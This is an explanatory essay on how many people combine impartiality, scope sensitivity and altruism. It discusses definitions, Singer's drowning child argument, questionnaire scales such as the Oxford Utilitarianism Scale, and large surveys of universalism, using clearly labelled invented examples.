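# How many people are impartial, scope-sensitive altruists?

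## Deciding what to count

An impartial, scope-sensitive altruist is a person who will make sacrifices to help others, gives equal weight to equal interests no matter whose they are, and cares how many individuals the help reaches. Psychologists and economists have studied each of these traits separately, but nobody has counted the people who combine all three. In *Effective Altruism and the Human Mind*, Schubert and Caviola (2024) ask whether the people open to roughly this outlook make up closer to 0.1% of the population or to 20%, and they report very different views among the organisers who try to recruit them. The number matters to anyone who raises money for distant causes, and writers on the long-term future have recently taken an interest in it because advanced AI might give some people vast resources. Much of the disagreement about the number could come from people counting different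 things.

### The three traits

Many everyday uses of "impartial" have nothing to do with morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) uses Bernard Gert's formal definition, on which a person is impartial towards a group in a certain respect if her actions in that respect don't depend on which members gain or lose. On this definition, nobody is simply impartial. A professor on a hiring committee may be even-handed among the candidates, and even-handed among her five children at home, without treating the candidates as she treats her children. Counting impartial people therefore requires specifying the group and the respect.

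Here the group is everyone with interests, and the respect is how much weight those interests get. Impartiality in this sense means giving equal weight to equal interests, regardless of one's relationship to the people who have them. *Effective Altruism* (Pummer and MacAskill 2019) gives an example in which Anya has 1 unit of well-being, Basilio has 10 and Chloe has 100. If Anya and Chloe swapped positions, the outcome would be exactly as good, whatever else is true of them. An impartial person can still favour the badly off. They may hold that an extra unit matters more when it goes to a person at 1 than to a person at 10, as long as they apply this rule to whoever is at 1. Impartial people disagree about whether "everyone" includes animals or people not yet born.

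Scope sensitivity means valuing help more when it reaches more individuals or does more good. Given a choice between restoring sight to two people and to twenty, a scope-sensitive person prefers the twenty. This requirement is deliberately weak and does not commit anyone to adding up benefits. If averting a mild headache is worth 0.01 units of well-being and averting a death is worth 1,000, plain addition makes it better to spare 200,001 people a headache than to save two lives. Pummer and MacAskill note that many people doubt any number of headaches could outweigh two deaths. A person with that doubt can still be scope-sensitive.

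Altruism means willingness to make a sacrifice to benefit others. Kraut (2025) writes that behaviour is normally called altruistic when it is motivated by a desire to benefit someone else for that person's sake. Altruism can also be defined by behaviour alone, so that researchers don't have to guess at motives, but Schefczyk and Peacock (2010), in *Altruism as a Thick Concept*, argue that this strays from how people use the word and that a psychological definition is better. The choice affects the count, because a donor who gives away a fifth of his income purely to impress his neighbours is an altruist only under the behavioural definition.

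A person can have any one of these traits without the others. A trustee of a public relief fund who splits the money equally among all the villages that apply, including her own birthplace, is impartial. But she never asks whether a village has twelve sick people or twelve hundred, and the money isn't hers. A health minister who ranks programmes by lives saved per pound, and drops a popular one when he finds a better one, is scope-sensitive. But he is spending other people's money, and he wouldn't spend a pound abroad even if it saved fifty times as many people there. The economist Amartya Sen calls even-handedness limited to a fixed group "closed" impartiality. A father who works nights and gives every spare pound to his children makes a real sacrifice for them, but he doesn't take strangers into account, however many there are.

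The trustee may not really be impartial, since a sick person in the big village gets a hundredth of what a sick person in the small one gets. For a utilitarian, giving people equal weight means caring about numbers. The philosopher John Taurek disagreed. If a lifeguard could save either one swimmer or five, he would have her toss a coin, because that gives all six the same chance, while going straight to the five gives the one no chance. His argument has drawn plenty of criticism, but tossing the coin is a recognisable way of respecting people equally. So even if a survey shows that people treat those near and far alike, it doesn't follow that they care about numbers.

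For the same reason, the three separate shares are not enough to work out the joint share, meaning the share of people who pass the bar on all three traits. Suppose 40% of a population is impartial, 40% is scope-sensitive and 30% is altruistic. If the traits were statistically independent, the joint share would be 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 4.8%. If every altruist also had the other two traits, it would be 30%, and if the traits tended to exclude one another, it could be zero. In general, for shares *a*, *b* and *c*, the joint share lies between max(0, *a* + *b* + *c* − 2) and min(*a*, *b*, *c*), which is often a wide interval. The only way to narrow it is to measure all three traits in the same people.

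### The drowning child

The classic statement of the outlook is Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). Singer, a moral philosopher, wrote it in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people in East Bengal into destitute refugees. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
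2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
3. People in rich countries can prevent such suffering and death by giving money, and much of what they would give up, such as new clothes they buy to look well dressed, is not of comparable importance.
4. So they ought to give the money, and they do wrong if they keep it.

Singer's argument depends mainly on its second premise, which he supports with an example. A man walking past a shallow pond sees a child drowning in it. Almost everyone agrees that he ought to wade in, even though his clothes will get muddy. But the principle behind this judgement applies regardless of distance, so it covers a stranger ten thousand miles away as well as a neighbour's child ten yards away. It also applies regardless of how many other people could help. Singer considers the objection that nobody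 owes more than £5, because £5 from everyone would be enough for the refugees. That would follow if everyone else did give £5. Because they don't, a person who gives more prevents more suffering.

Under the version above, which Singer thinks is correct, people should keep giving until the next gift would cause them and their dependants as much suffering as it relieved. Under a moderate version, people should prevent very bad things unless they would have to sacrifice something morally significant. Singer offered the moderate version to show that even following it would transform how people in rich countries live. He later conceded that it makes the duty too easy to escape, because someone can insist, without being obviously irrational, that fashionable clothes are morally significant.

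Singer's drowning child argument is explicitly impartial and altruistic. But the example involves only one child, so a reader can agree with every step and still feel no more urge to save a hundred people than to save one. Scope sensitivity appears only in the conclusion that we ought to prevent as much suffering as we can, and in Singer's later remark that aid should be of whatever type is most effective. Agreement about the drowning child is therefore a poor test of whether someone holds the whole outlook, and an even poorer test of whether they act on it. Singer expected very few people to do everything the argument requires.

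The main objection to impartiality is that we may favour those close to us, and perhaps must. The philosopher Richard Arneson says most people believe that partiality towards the near and dear is morally required, and that parents, for example, ought to put their own children ahead of other people's. The eighteenth-century writer William Godwin disagreed. In his example, a fire threatens a chambermaid and an archbishop whose books will benefit thousands, and Godwin would save the archbishop even if the chambermaid were his own mother. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects several explanations of why this kind of impartiality is mistaken. Bernard Williams argued that some personal projects are so much a part of who a person is that giving them up would leave her no reason to be moral, or even to go on living. Samuel Scheffler argued that people can't value a relationship for its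 own sake without seeing it as giving them special reasons to act.

Singer accepts that life may go better when each of us looks after our own affairs first, but he treats this as a rule of thumb that gives way when people are starving. He denies that anyone's interests count for more merely because they are that person's own. We can estimate the number of altruists without settling this dispute, but the dispute shows that many thoughtful people reject full impartiality on principle rather than out of selfishness or weakness of will. This is partly why a count that requires full impartiality will be small.

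### Neither a theory nor a movement

Neither utilitarians nor members of the effective altruism movement are the right group to count, though counting either would be convenient.

Utilitarianism is a theory of right action: an act is right if and only if no available alternative produces more well-being. Impartial, scope-sensitive altruism is a set of dispositions, and people can come to it from Kantian ethics, from religion, or from no theory at all. Singer, who leans towards utilitarianism, meant his argument to persuade non-utilitarians too. Effective altruism, the project of using evidence and reason to do the most good with given resources, is also looser than utilitarianism. In *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, MacAskill (2019) notes that it does not require people always to give up their own interests when others would gain more, does not permit every means to a good end, and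 does not assume that the good is just the sum of well-being. In a 2017 survey of 1,843 people in the movement, 52.8% said they leaned towards utilitarianism, while about a quarter had no opinion or did not know the terms. The respondents were self-selected and at least one misunderstood the word, but counting only utilitarians would clearly miss many people even within the movement.

Counting members of the effective altruism movement would miss some altruists and include some people who aren't altruists. People tried to work out how to do the most good, and then tried to do it, millennia before the movement existed, and Pummer and MacAskill suppose that many people alive today fit that description without having heard of the movement. Schubert and Caviola's study of New York University students gives this some support. They report that 25% agreed with the movement's key ideas after reading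 a short introduction, while only 7.4% could show that they clearly understood what effective altruism is. The 25% isn't an estimate of the share of altruists, because it is easy to agree with a sympathetic summary. Membership can also include people who aren't altruists because MacAskill's definition of effective altruism deliberately leaves out any duty to sacrifice. Somebody could spend a career researching which charities do the most good, sacrifice nothing, and belong to the movement without being an altruist in the sense used here.

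### Setting the bar

The definition has to specify how far people may favor themselves and their families. Strict impartiality requires them to give themselves and their own children the same weight as anyone else in every decision. Moderate impartiality lets people reserve some of their money, time and affection for themselves and those close to them, but requires them to weigh everyone equally in what they do for others beyond that. The health minister fails even the moderate standard because he gives his whole nation the priority that the standard allows only for himself and those close to him. A woman who would save her own son from a fire first, but who sends her donations wherever they do the most good, meets the moderate standard.

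She may think that special ties count in their own right, or that parental love is justified on impartial grounds because the world goes better when parents look after their own children. These views are on opposite sides of a long philosophical debate, but she could live the same way and make the same donations under either. An estimator could distinguish them only by asking about her reasons, and for most purposes doesn't need to.

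Impartial, scope-sensitive altruists may be a distinct kind of person or just the upper end of a scale that everyone is on. Pummer and MacAskill compare being an effective altruist to being a fast runner, who has to run fast enough but not at full speed all the time. If "enough" seems too vague, one can speak of degrees instead. If there were a distinct type, scores might show a separate cluster at the top that one could count. Schubert and Caviola and their colleagues gave Americans questionnaires on willingness to help distant others and on readiness to choose the most effective option, and both sets of scores formed a bell curve around a middling average. A bell curve has no natural cutoff, so any threshold is the researcher's choice. A rare type could still have gone unnoticed. One of the surveys had 259 respondents, so a type that made up 1% of people would have contributed only two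 or three of them, too few to form a visible cluster.

The remaining decision is what to accept as evidence. A researcher can record what people say they value, what they choose in an experiment with money at stake, or how they conduct their lives, and the three give different results. *The Psychology of (In)Effective Altruism* (Caviola, Schubert and Greene, 2021) reports that donors often name effectiveness as a main motive for giving. Yet in a survey of 3,000 American donors, only 9% reported giving on the basis of evidence about which charities do more good, and even that figure is self-reported. Among the New York students, scores for willingness to help distant others correlated at just 0.11 with donating a $20 payment to charity, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

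Conduct alone doesn't show what people value, because it also depends on their means and beliefs. A nurse with debts may have nothing to give. Some donors support a local charity because they wrongly believe that it does as much good per dollar as one in a poor country. Schubert and Caviola found that American participants rated two such charities about equally cost-effective, and that telling them otherwise shifted some of their choices abroad. Counting people as partial because of this false belief would be a mistake. An experiment can supply both the facts and the money, but the stakes are small and the participants are observed.

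### One town, many answers

In a hypothetical town, all 1,000 adults fill in a questionnaire that scores each of the three traits from 1 to 7, with impartiality scored once in the moderate sense and once in the strict sense. A researcher then gives each of them $100 to keep, donate to a charity in the town, or donate to one abroad that will help ten times as many people. Finally, she looks up who gave at least a tenth of last year's income to charities that save lives cheaply in poor countries. The invented counts below show how many people clear the stated score on all three traits and also pass each further test down the column.

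| Evidence required | Moderate, score 5 or more | Moderate, score 6 or more | Strict, score 5 or more | Strict, score 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated attitude | 150 | 40 | 20 | 8 |
| Attitude and choice in the experiment | 60 | 24 | 10 | 5 |
| Attitude, choice and conduct | 9 | 6 | 3 | 2 |

The share of impartial, scope-sensitive altruists in this town takes twelve values for the same residents, from 0.2% to 15%, depending on the definition. Requiring firm rather than slight agreement cuts the top-left figure by almost three quarters. Requiring strict impartiality cuts it by more than that, and requiring conduct cuts it by 94%.

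The table also leaves some people out. Suppose eleven more residents give a tenth of their income to the same charities because their congregation expects it, and score a lukewarm 4 on the questionnaire. A researcher who looked only at conduct would count at least 20 altruists, compared with 9 in the bottom-left cell. The eleven belong in the count only if they give for the recipients' sake, which the researcher can't tell from their bank statements.

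## Measuring the combined trait by questionnaire

Two questionnaires come closest to measuring the three traits together. The first, designed to study utilitarian thinking, was written by a team of philosophers and psychologists, most of them at Oxford. Caviola, a member of that team, later wrote the second with other colleagues to find out who is drawn to effective altruism. Respondents to both report opinions and intentions, which require no sacrifice, so the results bear only on the top row of the table for the imaginary town.

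### The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale

For years psychologists measured utilitarian thinking mainly with trolley problems. In one, respondents judge whether it is right to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. Those who approve tend to score higher on psychopathy, which is odd if approval reflects concern for everyone's welfare. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* that trolley problems measure only one half of utilitarianism, the willingness to harm some people for the sake of others.

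To measure the other half too, they collected 94 statements and asked 11 moral philosophers, including Peter Singer, to criticise the list. They gave the remaining 77 to 960 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Factor analysis, which finds statements that people tend to answer alike, eventually reduced the list to nine statements in two groups. Respondents rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and their score is the average of their ratings.

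Five of the statements measure impartial beneficence, which is how strongly someone endorses equal concern for everyone and sacrifice for everyone's good. The table paraphrases them and gives their loadings from *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*. A loading measures how closely answers to one statement track what the five have in common, with 1 as a perfect match.

| Statement | First sample | Second sample |
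|---|---|---|
| We should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone whose kidneys have failed | .78 | .74 |
| A person must sacrifice a leg if nothing else will save another's life in an emergency | .71 | .68 |
| It is wrong to keep money one doesn't need if donating it would help others a great deal | .56 | .57 |
| Failing to help someone is as wrong as actively harming them | .47 | .50 |
| People should care about all human beings equally and not favour those close to them | .44 | .38 |

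The other four statements measure instrumental harm, the acceptance of harming some people to help a greater number. One is that it is permissible to torture an innocent person to get information that would stop a bomb from killing hundreds.

In two samples, people on average disagreed slightly with both sets of statements. On a scale where 4 means neither agreeing nor disagreeing, the 960 workers averaged 3.75 for impartial beneficence and 3.37 for instrumental harm, and a second sample of 282 averaged 3.65 and 3.31. In each sample, 16% scored 5 or more on impartial beneficence, but only 5% of the first sample and 4% of the second did so on all nine statements combined. In *The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale*, a validation of the French translation, respondents averaged 4.10 and 3.19, so the average for impartial beneficence can fall on either side of the midpoint depending on who answers.

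The two attitudes were only weakly correlated, at 0.04 in the first sample and 0.14 in the second. When Kahane and colleagues split the 282 people at the middle of each scale, 50 scored high on both, 67 only on impartial beneficence, 47 only on instrumental harm and 118 on neither. If the attitudes were unrelated, about 40 people would have scored high on both. But among 81 people who work in moral philosophy, over half of them graduate students, the correlation was 0.75. People who have a theory that joins the two attitudes tend to accept or reject both, and most people don't have such a theory. The share of the general public who hold both attitudes could therefore be very different from the share among people who have studied ethics.

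The two attitudes may also go together in some lay populations. *People Who Identify with All of Humanity* (2026) used a Chinese translation of the questionnaire and reports its reliability, a measure from 0 to 1 of how consistently people answer a set of statements. Reliability was .79 for impartial beneficence, .86 for instrumental harm and .89 for all nine statements. If the two sets were unrelated, the last figure would have been about .72, so the two scores must have been strongly correlated, at roughly .7 if the statements varied about equally. Perhaps these respondents did link sacrifice with harm for the greater good, or perhaps many of them tended to agree with any statement, which would make a count of high scorers less trustworthy.

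Only one of the five statements concerns impartiality between people, as *The German translation of the Oxford utilitarianism scale* (2025) also notes, and that statement has the weakest loading in both samples. The 16% is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of impartial altruists. A man who answers 6 on the leg, the kidney and the money, 5 on failing to help, and 2 on caring about everyone equally averages 5 and joins the 16%, although he rejects impartiality. The woman from the previous section, who would save her own son from a fire first but sends her donations wherever they do the most good, might answer 7 on the money, 4 on failing to help, 3 on the leg, and 2 on both the kidney and equal care. Her average of 3.6 is slightly below that of the general public. The scale suits the strict standard of impartiality, but even by that standard it mostly measures willingness to sacrifice.

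The questionnaire handles scope sensitivity worse. None of the five statements mentions how many people get help. Only the harm statements mention numbers, so a respondent can endorse helping more people only by endorsing harming innocent people. Somebody who cares a great deal about how many people are helped but would never torture anyone gets the same score as somebody who doesn't care about the number at all.

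These faults matter less for comparing people than for counting them. Kahane and colleagues asked participants to imagine a $100 bonus that they could keep or give to a charity in the developing world, with their employer adding twice whatever they gave. Impartial beneficence correlated at 0.40 with the amount they said they would give, and instrumental harm at 0.03. People high on impartial beneficence also reported more concern for others' feelings and identified more with humanity as a whole, while people high on instrumental harm scored slightly lower on both. *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* found that effective altruists and people who have given an organ to a stranger score higher on impartial beneficence than comparison groups. The scale can therefore show that one group leans further towards sacrifice for strangers than another, but counting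 the people above some score does not give the number of impartial, scope-sensitive altruists.

### Separate scales for altruism and effectiveness

Caviola, Schubert and their colleagues thought the Oxford scale involved too much sacrifice and too much harm for their purpose. A person can give away 10% of her income without thinking that anyone owes a stranger a kidney, and she can choose the better of two charities without harming anybody. So the researchers wrote a long list of new statements and tested them over ten studies. The statements again fell into two groups. One measures expansive altruism, the willingness to spend one's own money or time on others, including distant people. The other measures effectiveness-focus, the readiness to choose the option that does the most good even when that feels uncomfortable. Before answering the second set, respondents imagine that they already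 intend to do good with a limited amount of money or time.

| Expansive altruism | Effectiveness-focus |
|---|---|
| Once my family has the basics, I want to use a significant part of my resources to improve the world | Helping one person is worth less than helping two people equally |
| I would make significant sacrifices for needy people I will never meet | What matters most is how much good each unit of resources does |
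| People in rich countries should donate a substantial share of their income | One should follow the evidence to the most effective option, even when one's feelings favour another |
| I would change my career to improve the lives of people in need | It is right to leave one person unhelped if this allows one to help more people |
| We should care a lot about people living thousands of years from now | One should usually help the larger group, even if it seems unfair |
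| Suffering matters about equally, whatever the species | It is wrong to do some good when another option would do much more |

On the same scale from 1 to 7, samples of 259 and 275 American online workers averaged 4.4 on each set. The standard deviation was 1.1, so about two thirds of people were within 1.1 points of the average. The reliabilities were 0.80 and 0.83, respectable for six statements. The two scores correlated at only 0.23, so each accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Many people would make sacrifices for strangers without much caring whether their help does the most good, or care about effectiveness but would rather not make the sacrifices themselves.

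In the giving tasks, participants with high expansive altruism gave away more (a correlation of 0.34), while effectiveness-focus barely predicted the amount (0.09). People high on effectiveness-focus were more inclined to help a larger number of anonymous victims over one identified victim (0.29), and to concentrate their money on the more effective charity instead of splitting it (0.25). Expansive altruism barely predicted either choice. Both scores predicted how far people would favour a highly effective charity over their own favourite (0.29 and 0.26). Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*, found that people who had given an organ to a stranger scored higher than a comparison group on expansive altruism but lower on effectiveness-focus. An estimate based on only one of the two scores would therefore count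 people who lack the combined trait.

The link between attitude and giving looks much weaker when real money is at stake. The 0.11 correlation mentioned earlier, between expansive altruism and donating a $20 payment, comes from a later study that used the same scale. In that study, effectiveness-focus had no detectable relation to whether people donated.

Demographic differences were small. In two pooled American samples totaling 534 people, politically liberal respondents scored higher on both scales (0.33 for expansive altruism, 0.16 for effectiveness-focus), and so did younger respondents. Women scored slightly higher on expansive altruism and men on effectiveness-focus. Of the 75 people who averaged 5 or more on both scales, 73% were men, compared with 54% of the whole sample. Surprisingly, people with more education and higher incomes scored lower on expansive altruism. This pattern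 may be specific to people who do online tasks for pay. Part of the education effect came from the statement about changing careers, and people who have spent years qualifying for a profession have more to lose by leaving it.

The scales are somewhat circular, because the researchers dropped statements that didn't predict interest in effective altruism. Effectiveness-focus later correlated at 0.49 with agreeing with a summary of effective altruism, and expansive altruism at 0.32, but the researchers had chosen the statements partly for producing such correlations. The selection also affects what a high score means, because they would have dropped a statement that separates impartial people from partial ones but doesn't predict interest in effective altruism.

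The expansive altruism scale also mixes what people would do themselves, what they think others should do, and which beings they think matter, so very different people can get the same score. For example, a woman who gives 7 to the statements about donors in rich countries, future people and animals, and 3 to each of the three about her own money, sacrifices and career, averages 5. A man who cares only about people alive now gives 7 to all four statements about giving, sacrifice and careers, but 1 to the statements about future people and animals. He also averages 5. The woman mildly disagrees with every statement about what she would do herself, so she isn't an altruist by the definition used here. The man may well be one, depending on whether "everyone" has to include animals and future people. Raising the cutoff to 6 excludes both of them, so it removes people who wouldn't make sacrifices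 themselves, but also some committed altruists.

### How many people score high on both

The same people filled in both scales, so the results directly show the share who scored high on both. The table shows how many people averaged at least 4, 5 or 6 on both scales.

| Sample | People | 4 or more on both | 5 or more on both | 6 or more on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US online workers | 534 | 49% | 14% | 3% |
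| New York University, business school pool | 96 | 39% | 6% | 2% |
| New York University, all subjects | 938 | 51.5% | 11.8% | 1.7% |
| Self-identified effective altruists | 226 | 95% | 81% | 33% |

These shares are roughly what one would get from two weakly correlated bell curves. A score of 5 is 0.6 points, or 0.55 standard deviations, above the American average of 4.4, and 29.3% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. If the two scores were independent, 0.293 × 0.293, or 8.6%, of people would score at least 5 on both. The correlation of 0.23 raises this to about 11%. For a score of at least 6, the share would be 7.3% on each scale and 0.5% on both if the scores were independent. The correlation raises the joint share to about 1%.

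The actual figures of 14% and 3% are higher, partly because of rounding. An average of six whole-number answers moves in steps of one sixth, so everyone who scores exactly 5 counts as "5 or more", whereas a smooth curve would put half of them just below 5. After correcting for this, the two bell curves predict 48%, 13% and 1.4% for the three bars. The first two predictions are within about a percentage point of the actual figures, so no special link between the two traits is needed to explain the results at those levels.

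The prediction of 1.4% amounts to about 7 people in 534, but 15 reached the top group. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval for the observed share is wide, from about 1.7% to 4.6%, but chance alone would rarely produce 15 when about 7 are expected. A small group of people may really combine the traits, much as moral philosophers combine the two halves of the Oxford scale. Alternatively, some people may have clicked 6 or 7 all the way down the page, which would put them in the top group because all twelve statements are worded so that agreeing raises the score. Eight such people would be enough to explain the excess. Adding statements worded the other way round would help to distinguish between these explanations, because people who agree with everything would no longer score high.

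The 226 effective altruists, whom Caviola and his colleagues recruited through social media, averaged 5.6 on expansive altruism and 6.0 on effectiveness-focus. Those who identified most strongly with the movement averaged 6.0 and 6.3. So a cutoff of 6 is close to the average for the most committed members, and two thirds of the whole group don't meet it. A cutoff of 5 fits the group better but includes anyone who slightly agrees with most of the statements. It's also unclear how much of the difference between effective altruists and everyone else existed before they joined. Some may have come to agree with "it is wrong to do some good when another option would do much more" only after hearing people in the movement defend it.

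Another problem is that the American figures come from Mechanical Turk users who were not chosen to represent the country. The two New York samples show how much recruitment can matter, since students recruited through the business school averaged 4.1 on expansive altruism, against 4.6 for the broader sample from the same university. Their joint share of 2% at the top bar represents two students. One of the researchers later suggested that 14% was the better guide to how many Americans share these attitudes. For the number likely to become deeply involved in effective altruism, he preferred the 6% from the business school sample and thought even that was probably too high.

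### From agreeing to clicking

Researchers recruited 1,045 students for the larger New York survey and kept 938 after removing those who had rushed or failed an attention check. The students filled in both scales, read a one-page introduction to effective altruism, and rated how far they agreed with it and whether they wanted to learn more. On all four measures, 83 students (8.8%) scored 5 or higher. On the two scales alone, 111 did, so the last two measures removed only 28. Only 12 of the 83 clearly knew what effective altruism was beforehand, so few of them can have got their answers from the movement.

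Almost 63% of the students said they could imagine donating a tenth of their income to the most effective charities, a figure the researchers called completely implausible. When asked about a newsletter on effective altruism, 27% said they would be interested in signing up. At the end of the survey, these students saw a link to a sign-up website, and about 22 of them, or 2.3% of the sample, clicked on it. The newsletter gained two subscribers with New York University addresses in that period, at most about 0.2% of the sample.

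Neither 2% nor 0.2% should replace the 8.8%, because somebody might care deeply about strangers and not want more email, and some students may have signed up later with a private address. Other offers attracted more students, with 5.7% clicking for a free book and 17 university addresses joining the newsletter of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good. Clicking took only a little time, so these responses can't measure altruism. They do show that saying yes on a survey page is a very poor predictor of what someone will do, even when the action is only a click.

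Students' reports about their past were just as unreliable. Nearly 15% described themselves as members of the effective altruism community, but when the researchers asked for details of any involvement in the university's group or its fellowship, only eight students (0.85%) gave a credible answer. The rest probably claimed membership because "effective altruism" sounded like a good thing to be part of.

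### A better sample and a vaguer question

The other studies lack a sample like that of Pulse, a recurring survey of US adults by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. For *Wave 2 of Pulse*, Elsey and Moss (2025) surveyed about 5,600 people between February and April 2025 and weighted the answers to match the adult population on age, sex, income, race, education, region and party. People who hadn't heard of effective altruism read a few sentences about it, and 57% reacted positively, 36% neutrally and 7% negatively. Democrats liked it more than Republicans did (67% against 50%). The overall reaction was very slightly less positive than in the first wave in 2024.

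The 57% is good evidence that few Americans object to the idea, but almost no evidence of how many have the trait. The sentences describe people who use reasoning and evidence to find the best ways of doing good, for example by comparing what charities achieve per dollar. They list some causes, such as global poverty and factory farming, but don't mention giving up any of one's own money, or leaving a worthy local charity without funds because another does more good. People can approve of effective altruists without planning to become one, just as they can approve of blood donors without planning to give blood. While writing their scales, Caviola and his colleagues noticed that a large majority of people endorse effectiveness in the abstract, so they filled the effectiveness-focus scale with uncomfortable trade-offs.

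Pulse is more useful as evidence of how often people falsely claim to know a term. Among the adults surveyed, 12% said they had heard of effective altruism. Elsey and Moss then asked those who thought they understood the term to explain it, and on a strict reading of their answers only about 1% of adults knew what it meant. *Pulse 2024* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) reported almost the same two figures from the first wave, about seven months earlier. The list of terms also included "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up, and 8% of people said they had heard of it.

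A respondent can claim to know an invented term with one careless tick, but averaging 6 on both of Caviola's scales requires agreeing with nearly all of twelve statements, so false positives should be rarer on the scales. Even rare false positives could matter, though, because the eight surplus people in the top group of American workers are only 1.5% of the sample. That is less than a fifth of the share of Americans who claim to know an invented term.

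## Measuring impartiality between people

Economists ask respondents to divide a sum of money between a stranger and someone close to them, such as a friend. How evenly they split it measures their universalism, the degree to which a person treats strangers and members of their own groups alike when dividing resources. The task makes respondents choose between two people, which they don't have to do when they simply agree that people should care about all human beings equally. It is the nearest thing to a direct test of impartiality between people, and researchers have run it on representative samples in much of the world.

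### Dividing $1,000

Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025), in *Universalism*, report the largest study of this kind, the Global Universalism Survey. It covered 63,788 people in 60 countries with 85% of the world's population. Gallup's interviewers questioned them between September 2020 and February 2021, nearly always by telephone. A typical interview went like this:

1. The interviewer asked the respondent to imagine that she had earned $1,000 but had to give all of it to two other people with the same standard of living. Outside the US, the interviewer named a comparable sum in local currency.
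2. The respondent said how much she would give to a member of one of her own groups if the rest went to a random stranger from her country. A computer picked the group at random from five: her family, her friends, her neighbours, people of her religion and people of her ethnic background.
3. She made the same decision for another of the five groups.
4. She divided the money between a random stranger from her country and a random stranger from anywhere in the world.

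Each decision's score is the percentage of the money that goes to the more distant person, so an equal split scores 50. An invented respondent might answer as follows.

| Decision | To the nearer person | To the more distant person | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family member or stranger from her country | $800 | $200 | 20 |
| Person of her religion or stranger from her country | $500 | $500 | 50 |
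| Stranger from her country or stranger from anywhere | $550 | $450 | 45 |

Her domestic universalism is 35, the average of the first two scores, and her foreign universalism is 45. Her overall score is 40, the average of those two figures, so her last decision counts as much as the other two together. The average across all countries was 37.

Her score also depends on which two groups the computer happened to pick. If it had picked neighbours instead of family, and she treats neighbours like anyone else, she would have scored 47.5. Six of the ten possible pairs leave out family, so someone who favours only her family has a 60% chance of not being asked the question that would reveal it.

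### Who splits equally

About 26% of respondents split the money equally in all three decisions, while 17% gave strangers at most a fifth. Half of all individual decisions were equal splits. If each person's decisions were independent of one another, only 12.5% of people (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) would split equally all three times. The actual share is about twice that, so even-handedness is at least partly a stable trait.

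As an estimate of the share of impartial people, 26% is too high by the strict standard, because it includes people who would have favoured their family if the interviewer had asked about them. It may be too low by the moderate standard, which permits some favouritism towards family. If the computer picked family, the woman from the first section who would save her own son from a fire might give him the whole $1,000, and she would then not be counted in the 26% even if she treated everyone else alike.

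On average, people gave about 63% of the money to the nearer person. They favoured family most, and favoured friends and neighbours more than people who only shared their religion or ethnic background. To test whether people thought this was right, Cappelen and colleagues asked a random half of the respondents to do what they considered morally right. This lowered the nearer person's share by only 0.6 percentage points, so most people who favour their own groups seem to think that doing so is morally acceptable. Telling some respondents that both recipients were equally good people made no detectable difference.

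Country averages for the more distant person ranged from about 26% in China, India and Israel to 46% in Ethiopia. But differences between countries explain only 8.4% of the variation between individuals, so each country has many people at both ends of the scale. People in richer countries were, if anything, slightly less universalist, with a correlation of −0.24 between a country's income per head and its average score.

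Domestic and foreign universalism correlated at only 0.32 across individuals. Many people who treat their compatriots alike still put them ahead of foreigners, which Sen calls "closed" impartiality. People in East Asia, North Africa and the Middle East were relatively even-handed within their own countries, while Western Europeans were relatively even-handed between compatriots and foreigners.

Differences between demographic groups were small. Within a country, people above the median age gave the more distant person 1.9 percentage points less than younger people did, and men gave 2.1 points less than women. Both gaps were about the same size in rich and poor countries. Religious people and people with higher incomes were also slightly less universalist. Graduates were more universalist than non-graduates in rich Western countries, but less universalist in low- and middle-income countries.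 An estimate based on Western surveys could therefore get the link with education backwards for most of the world.

Universalists leaned left. They were more supportive of reducing inequality, helping the poor abroad and admitting immigrants, and less supportive of a strong military, but the links were modest. A score of 50 rather than 0 was associated with a shift of 0.06 to 0.17 points on a four-point agreement scale. Universalism explained very little of people's politics in poorer countries, but it matters more in the West. *Moral Universalism and the Structure of Ideology* (Enke, Rodríguez-Padilla and Zimmermann, 2022) surveyed about 11,000 people in the US, Australia, France, Germany and Sweden, and found that universalism predicted policy views much better than income, wealth, education or religiosity did. It also found that people on the right supported redistribution as much as people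 on the left when the money stayed in the local community, so a low universalism score doesn't mean that someone is ungenerous.

Living in a democracy may make people more universalist. In the global survey, people who had spent more of their lives under democratic institutions scored higher, after adjusting for age and country. Migrants from more democratic countries also scored higher than other migrants living in the same place, but only on domestic universalism. The effects are small and depend on how the researchers cleaned the data.

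The data needed cleaning because in 11% of decisions the stranger got more than the nearer person. Some respondents may have meant this, but Cappelen and colleagues suspected that many had misunderstood the question, or that interviewers had written down the amount for the wrong recipient. They checked the answers against a question about whether people had helped a stranger in the past month. Among people who gave strangers up to half of the money, those who gave more were more likely to have helped. Above half, those who gave more were less likely to have helped, as one would expect if many of the answers were the wrong way round. So the researchers flipped the answers of the 6.8% of respondents who most consistently favoured the stranger, which changed the typical score in this group from 100 to 0. With the original answers, the results on democracy are not statistically significant. Flipping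 has no effect on the 26%, who always split equally, but it probably accounts for a good part of the 17%.

### From hypothetical money to real giving

People might divide imaginary money more evenly than real money. Enke, Rodríguez-Padilla and Zimmermann (2021), in *Moral Universalism*, tested this on an earlier version of the task, in which Americans divided $100. They had 273 online workers make the choices twice, a week apart, once hypothetically and once with a chance that the recipients would be paid. After a correction for random error, the two sets correlated at 0.50. Among 79 people who made the choices for real money twice, the correlation was 0.45. So hypothetical choices predict real ones about as well as real ones predict each other. But even in the paid version, the researchers supplied the money and the participants could not keep any of it.

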